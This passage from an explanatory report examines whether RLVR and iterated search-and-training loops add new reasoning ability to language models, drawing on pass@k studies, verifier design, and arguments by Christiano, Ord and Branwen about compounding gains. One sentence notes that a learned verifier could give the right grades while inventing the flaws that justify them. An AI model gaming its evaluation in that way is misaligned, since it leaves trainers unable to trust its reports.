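*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. The base model caught up when only final answers were checked, as in the earlier study. The trained model stayed clearly ahead under the stricter count on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On easier sets, both models solved most problems within a few attempts, and training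 brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues used a model with eight billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand, but it could still favour a trained model's tidy style over a base model's correct but sketchy argument. Yue and colleagues had also checked by hand the base model's solutions to the AIME 2024 problems it solved least often, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. So lucky answers inflate the base model's coverage, but they don't account for all of it.

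Wen and colleagues also explain how rewards based only on answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound attempts earn on average 0.49 more than this and flawed ones 0.21 less, so training tends to favour sound reasoning, though it still reinforces flawed attempts that reach the right answer. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Once every answer to a question is right, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the flawed reasoning can persist.

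### How solid the crossings are

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested whether the crossings could be due to chance. At token limits between 3,000 and 16,000, only one of nine public RLVR models clearly led its base model at a small k and clearly trailed it at a larger one, and that result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Four of the nine models came from Yue's study. All four of their curves visibly crossed, but three of the crossings were within the range expected by chance. These results aren't evidence that the curves don't cross, because with 1,000 problems the analysis had only about a 20% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one it estimated for one of the other models.

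The limit on answer length mattered a great deal. The table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Trained model's lead, one attempt (points) | Trained model's lead, most attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (64 attempts) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (256 attempts) |
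| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (64 attempts) |

More than half of the trained model's lead at 8,000 tokens disappears when the base model has enough tokens to finish. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found the same thing across 20 released models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their gains came from finishing within the token limit and answering more reliably, and rarely from solving problems the starting model couldn't. Some gains come from formatting. In a short training run in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to follow a set format, but changed much less when the format didn't matter.

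Chen Yang then compared four models on 1,060 competition problems that weren't in DeepScaleR's training set, with 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. One was ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues released in 2025 in reply to Yue's study. They argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow, so they trained a small model for much longer, on programming, science and logic puzzles as well as mathematics. They reported that it solved some kinds of task that the base model failed at, regardless of the number of attempts. The last two columns are calculated from the differences Chen Yang published.

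| Trained model | Lead, one attempt (points) | Lead, 128 attempts (points) | Problems only the base model solved | Problems only the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The crossing is statistically solid for both small models but for neither 7B model. ProRL's longer training gave it a larger single-attempt lead than DeepScaleR had, but no better coverage. This counts against the claim that longer training expands the range of competition mathematics problems a model can solve. It has little bearing on logic puzzles, where Liu and colleagues found their strongest evidence.

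Every trained model also solved problems that its base model missed in all 128 attempts. Some of these may be luck, since a base model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would miss it all 128 times about half the time. But a curve that shows only gains minus losses can hide both. Skywork's lead is almost exactly zero because its 21 gains are offset by 22 losses.

The losses come from trained models settling on a wrong answer. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, the small trained models nearly always finished their solutions, and more than half of their answers were the same wrong one. When Chen Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine such problems, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts, even with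 the first 4,096 tokens supplied. The sharpening example predicts this outcome when a wrong solution is the most likely one before training.

Training improved results on most hard problems. Without the 33 lost problems, about 3% of the total, neither small model would fall behind. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds the losses among problems the base model rarely solves, and proposes a way to protect those solutions during training.

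### Combining old skills

Released models differ in many ways at once, and only their developers know what was in their pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds that coverage doesn't show which strategy a model used. Controlled tasks avoid both problems because researchers choose the model's training data and can check each step.

In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the result of another. Afterward, the model could handle longer chains of functions than any in that training. This is a good candidate for a new ability, since knowing each function had not been enough for the model to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) acknowledges that training can strengthen strategies in this way, but reports that in its controlled experiments,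 choosing among the model's existing strategies often contributed more.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, investigated when such combination works. Three small language models learned the parts of synthetic tasks, and Qu measured how well they performed each part and whether they ever produced a complete solution. Models that had mastered every part could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the parts, models occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised their success rate substantially. What training can add therefore depends on the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in standard RLVR, where the problems that most need new methods provide no reward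 to learn from.

All of these tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters. No one seems to have published a comparable test of a frontier model, and the companies that train such models mostly don't release the base versions.

### From one in a million to one in two

Suppose training raises the pass rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two. By the strict definition, training has added no ability, because the base model could already produce the solution. That definition would also credit a program that types random characters with the ability to prove every provable theorem. Yue and colleagues recognise this and base their argument on budgets of 128 or 1,024 attempts, which are practical to run. With 1,024 attempts, the base model in this example has a 0.1% chance of success, so by their standard the trained model has a new ability.

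The difference is even greater in practice. The base model needs about 690,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and somebody then has to recognise the correct answer. A checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers would pass about 20,000 wrong answers for each correct one. If a task requires three such steps in a row, the base model succeeds once in 10¹⁸ attempts and the trained model once in eight.

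If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, the base model already had a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, so training has mainly saved compute. Most measured gains in RLVR models look like this. On problems that the base model solved once in 128 attempts and ProRL still solved at least once, ProRL's pass rate was typically seven times as high.

If a model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can hardly raise that rate by training on that problem alone. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success to learn from. The improvement has to come from training on easier or related problems, as it did for AlphaProof.

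### Why repeated rounds stall

Repeated rounds of search and training tend to use up the variety that search depends on, even though an improved model can in principle search again and produce better training data. Suppose a model uses method A in 80% of its attempts and method B in 20%. On the training problems, A works 80% of the time and B 40%. If each round trains the model to reproduce its correct attempts, the ratio of B to A halves every round. After ten rounds, accuracy on these problems has risen from 72% to almost 80%, but B's share has fallen to 0.02%. A harder problem that only B can solve now takes thousands of attempts instead of a handful.

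Something similar happens in real training. *Select and Improve* cites an experiment in which a model had learned several strategies in pretraining, and reinforcement learning settled on the single most accurate one. Chen Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and counted how many different answers it gave to each problem over 256 attempts. GRPO reduced the average from 18.2 to about 4, while fine-tuning the same base model on worked solutions reduced it to 8.6. On 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts at each, the fine-tuned model still solved 24 more than the base model. The GRPO models fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096, a gap small enough to be chance. Fine-tuning, like distillation, had the advantage of using solutions from outside the model.

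More randomness restores only part of the lost variety. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, and its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 during training also helped only a little.

Errors in the checker accumulate too. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, 5% contain a mistake that the checker misses, and the checker rejects the rest. A model that learns to reproduce the accepted answers perfectly is right 67% of the time. The checker now accepts everything the model writes, so another round changes nothing, and the process can't detect the errors in the remaining third of the answers.

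If the checker is the model itself, these figures also show the generation-verification gap closing. Before training, filtering raises accuracy from 10% to 67%, a gap of 57 points. After training, filtering removes nothing, so the gap is zero, although a third of the answers are still wrong.

Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap in many models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). For one family of models, the table shows how much filtering improved results on the GSM8K word problems, relative to the room for improvement. The model either judged an answer immediately or reasoned before giving a yes or no.

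| Qwen1.5 model (parameters) | Immediate judgement | Judgement after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6% | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 billion | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 7 billion | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| 14 billion | −6.1% | 1.8% |
| 32 billion | −2.3% | 3.1% |
| 72 billion | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The smallest model couldn't improve its answers by judging them. Song and colleagues report that, with suitable methods of judging, the relative gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy grows with pretraining compute. In this model family, it grows up to seven billion parameters and is irregular after that. Two of the larger models did worse when their answers were filtered by immediate judgements than with no filter. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The share of problems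 solved at least once in many attempts also fell, even as accuracy with a single attempt rose.

### Training the verifier as well

A gap that closes because the model has become as good as its judge can reopen if the judge improves. DeepSeek tried improving the judge with DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check exactly. DeepSeek first trained a judge, called a verifier, on proofs that experts had graded. A verifier could learn to give the right grade but invent the flaws that justify it, so DeepSeek also trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real. It then used the verifier's grades as the reward for training the proof writer, which also had to assess its own proofs and received a higher reward for assessing them accurately.

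As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so DeepSeek used more compute for checking. It ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used further runs to confirm or reject the reported flaws, and trained the next verifier on the resulting labels. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely.

With a large search at inference time, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These scores show that a learned verifier can support very strong results without exact checking. They don't show how many more rounds would have helped. If every run of the verifier misses an error in a proof, that proof still enters the training data as correct.

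## Whether the gains compound across model generations

A developer can train a new model on the results of an older model's search, then run the same search with the new model. If the new model performs better before searching, its search may find solutions the old one couldn't, and those results can train a third model. In the experiments described above, the gains often stalled after two or three rounds. But developers also change the checker, the problems and the size of the model between generations, so those experiments don't show whether gains would continue over a longer series.

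### Three versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, whose toy model of Hex appears above, proposed such a loop as a way to build capable AI systems that still do what people want. His scheme is called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current model, for example by splitting the question into smaller ones and giving one to each copy. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the resulting answers directly. The cycle then repeats with copies of the new model.

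In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared this scheme with DeepMind's Go program, in which tree search amplifies the network and training distils the result. He hoped that if powerful AI systems turned out to resemble AlphaGo Zero, developers could build a safe form of amplification directly into them.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord considers applying AlphaGo Zero's training loop to language models. Developers could start with GPT-4o, have it reason at great length as o1 does, and train a second model to give the final answers without the reasoning. If this worked, the second model would be stronger than GPT-4o with the same inference compute, and its own long reasoning would produce better answers for training a third.

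AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Ord treats this as a proof of concept but doubts that it will carry over easily to language models. With them, the loop of search and training might level off early, need far more parameters in every round, or take years of engineering.

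Ord is concerned with what the loop would mean for governance. If companies use search mainly to serve customers, every answer costs more, and a hundredfold increase in inference compute means the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. Rules based on training compute also become less useful. He estimates that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute.

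If companies use search mainly in training, the public may not find out how strong the best models are. Ord reads the EU AI Act as requiring oversight of a model above its compute threshold only when the company deploys it. He therefore favours rules that make companies disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in January 2025, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 solves a problem after many wrong turns, the developer can cut the wrong turns and train the next model on the clean solution. In his view, the gains from search alone level off quickly, and a better model to guide the search soon helps more than extra searching. The developer needs the search results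 to train that better model.

On this account, most of the compute in a training data centre would go into search, as it did for AlphaZero, and outsiders might never see the intermediate models. If a new level of quality costs 1,000 times as much per answer as the old one, the developer can keep training until it costs 100 times as much, then 10 times, and eventually less than the old level did.

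Branwen inferred all this from outside OpenAI, mostly from the speed of its progress from o1 to o3. In later replies he was more doubtful, and expected the loop to level off on tasks where answers can't be checked exactly. He couldn't tell whether OpenAI was wrong to be so confident or knew something he didn't.

### When the total has a limit

Let g₁ be the gain from the first round, and suppose that each later gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

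$$g_1\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If r is below 1, the total cannot exceed g₁/(1 − r). If r is 1, every round adds the same amount and the total has no limit. The table assumes the first round adds 10 units.

| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 128 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | none |
| 1.05 | 55 | 331 | none |

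After five rounds, the last three rows are hard to tell apart, especially if the measurements are noisy. But one of these processes will stop at 200 units, one will continue at a steady pace, and one will accelerate. The language-model experiments above are too short to distinguish these cases, because rStar-Math ran for only four rounds and Search-E1 for three.

Gains that shrink every round can still add up to an unlimited total. If the gains are 10, then 10/2, then 10/3 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though after 1,000 rounds it is only about 75. Whether gains shrink also depends on how they are measured. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't exceed 100%, so gains in accuracy eventually have to shrink even if the model is improving steadily on harder problems. Elo ratings and the length of the tasks a model can complete have no such maximum.

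r can also change abruptly. Take the invented system from the first section, which scores 20% with 1 unit of compute and 50% with 100. Suppose that training on the results of the 100-unit search lets the model reach any given accuracy with a hundredth of the compute, so that it now scores 50% with 1 unit. The next 100-unit search then scores 73%, which used to take 10,000 units. After another round of training, the search scores 77%.

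The three rounds add 30, 23 and 4 points. A fourth adds nothing, because the system never scored above 77% at any budget. An accuracy that once took 100,000 units of compute now takes 1, but the maximum is still 77%. For the gains to continue, training has to raise that maximum too. In the coverage tests in the previous section, it did so on some problems, but losses on others often cancelled out the improvement.

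### What determines r

Accurate checking matters most on tasks without an answer key, where errors the checker misses become training data. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues describe one way to train without a key. The current model writes several answers to a question, and a frozen copy of the original model combines them into one reference answer, resolving contradictions and filling gaps. Training then moves the current model towards this reference. The combined answer can be better than any single attempt if different attempts get different parts right. But the frozen copy does not improve with the current model, which could limit later rounds.

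The loop also needs new problems at the right difficulty. GRPO needs groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. With 16 answers per group, nearly every group is mixed when the pass rate is 50%, but only 15% are when it is 1% or 99%. A model that has mastered its training problems therefore needs harder ones that it can still solve some of the time.

Model capacity limits how far training can replace search. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that a model could in principle answer a mathematics problem with a single token if the answer is a number. For a software project, it has to write at least a concise version of the code, however well trained it is. A developer can get around some limits by making each new model larger than the last, but each round then costs more.

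Rising compute requirements can slow the loop even when r is 1. If every round adds the same gain but takes ten times as much compute as the last, the total gain grows only with the logarithm of compute, just as it does for search. According to figures that Ord cites, the compute used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a developer could run a new round about every 17 months.

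In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that further gains from reinforcement learning require steeply increasing amounts of compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could manage such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning.

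Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the comparison is interesting but gives the 10,000 figure little weight. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and each chart has only a few points. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute. If o1's slope doubled, 100 times as much training would be enough. Epoch AI thinks better algorithms and training tasks have probably improved the slope since o1, but it has no direct measurement.

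### Why Go is a favourable case

Self-play in Go easily meets most of these conditions. The rules determine the winner exactly, so the check stays reliable however strong the program becomes. The program can generate as many games as its compute allows. Both sides use the same network, so the opponent improves as fast as the program does and the games stay evenly matched, whereas a fixed set of mathematics problems gets easier as the model improves.

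Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo partly on these grounds, in an essay published by MIRI. He imagined a network whose Go moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to imitate the longer runs, and a third could learn from the second. If nobody checked who won, the loop would give no sign that the moves had stopped improving. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because its value function learns from the results of finished games.

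Formal mathematics is the language task most like Go. Lean checks proofs exactly, but it doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving, so a developer still has to find or generate worthwhile statements. Branwen likewise noted that a program could produce valid but worthless theorems forever.

Programming shares some of Go's advantages. A computer can measure a program's running time and generate endless new inputs. But tests can miss errors, and unlike a Go opponent, they don't get harder as the model improves. Logic puzzles are easy to generate and check, though it is unclear how much practice on them helps with anything else.

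Essays and legal advice have no exact check. Ord suggests a developer could have a model write many essays, edit each one several times, and keep those that score best for originality, insight and freedom from detectable errors. Errors the scoring can't detect would stay in the training data. In experimental science, checks can be reliable, but a single one may take months, so a loop that needs millions of them isn't practical.

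### What released models show

If search results compound, each generation of models should do better than the last at the same inference budget. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord measured this from one generation to the next by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do with as few tokens as the older model used, then attributed the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

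| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training, based on results with Sonnet 3.7's reasoning mode switched off. But even with reasoning off, the model wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.5, and Ord's method corrects for that extra length.

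The split shows who pays for the gain better than it shows what caused it. Sonnet 3.5 couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the 28 points depend on both training and longer reasoning. Ord says that training taught the model to use the extra tokens. His comparison also covers only the step from a base model to a first reasoning model. He considers the changes between later generations of reasoning models more important, but public data can't isolate them.

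One reply to Ord is that developers can use the results of inference to train later models. If the next model learns to reach in 1,000 tokens the answers that now take 30,000, part of the gain in the third column moves into the second. The high share from longer reasoning would then be a temporary feature of the newest models.

Costs have fallen fast. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only a factor of about three, or a factor of five over a full year at the same rate. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in one and a half to two years.

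Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models do unusually well on them and are more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size also probably can't be good general agents, however they are trained. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects both patterns to continue, with frontier access becoming more expensive while cheaper models quickly match today's best.

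Falling prices support only half of the argument for compounding, that expensive results become cheap. Prices would fall even if search results contributed nothing to the next model's abilities, because new chips cost less per operation, better software runs the same model more efficiently, and developers have trained models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI lists distillation alongside these causes but doesn't estimate how much it contributed.

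Rising inference costs are equally weak evidence against compounding. Redwood Research notes that a model may use more tokens because it is doing more work. If one model spends $5 on a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor spends $40 on a task that takes eight hours, the cost per task has risen eightfold but hasn't changed relative to the cost of human labour. This kind of improvement could continue without making AI uneconomical. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was like this, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so this remains a guess. A reasonable test would be to compare the growth in spending per task with the growth in task length.

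### What companies say about their training data

Even a clear gain at equal inference cost wouldn't show that training on search results caused it. The new model may also have more pretraining, better-filtered text, a new architecture and more expert-written problems, and companies rarely publish enough to separate these effects. The order of releases doesn't show which model was trained on another's outputs, since a company can train a small public model on the outputs of a large one that it never releases. Ruiloba Portilla found that generating training data is getting cheaper, but couldn't observe the loop for this reason.

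Model outputs can also end up in training data by accident. DeepSeek said in 2025 that the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it hadn't deliberately added synthetic data.

Several companies say they use one generation of models to help train the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said o3 had helped produce the training data, and described a loop in which each generation does more to prepare data for its successor. Alibaba's Qwen team said in its 2025 report on Qwen3 that Qwen2.5 models had generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for pretraining. Neither company published a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of other data.

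DeepSeek says that to train DeepSeek-R1, it used a model partway through reinforcement learning to write solutions, kept the good ones, retrained the original base model on them together with other data, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about two points more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning only once and had never trained on such data. In competition mathematics, the second pass therefore added very little to the 62 points gained in the first. The extra stages were also meant to make the answers more readable and improve the model on other tasks, so the small difference understates what they achieved overall.
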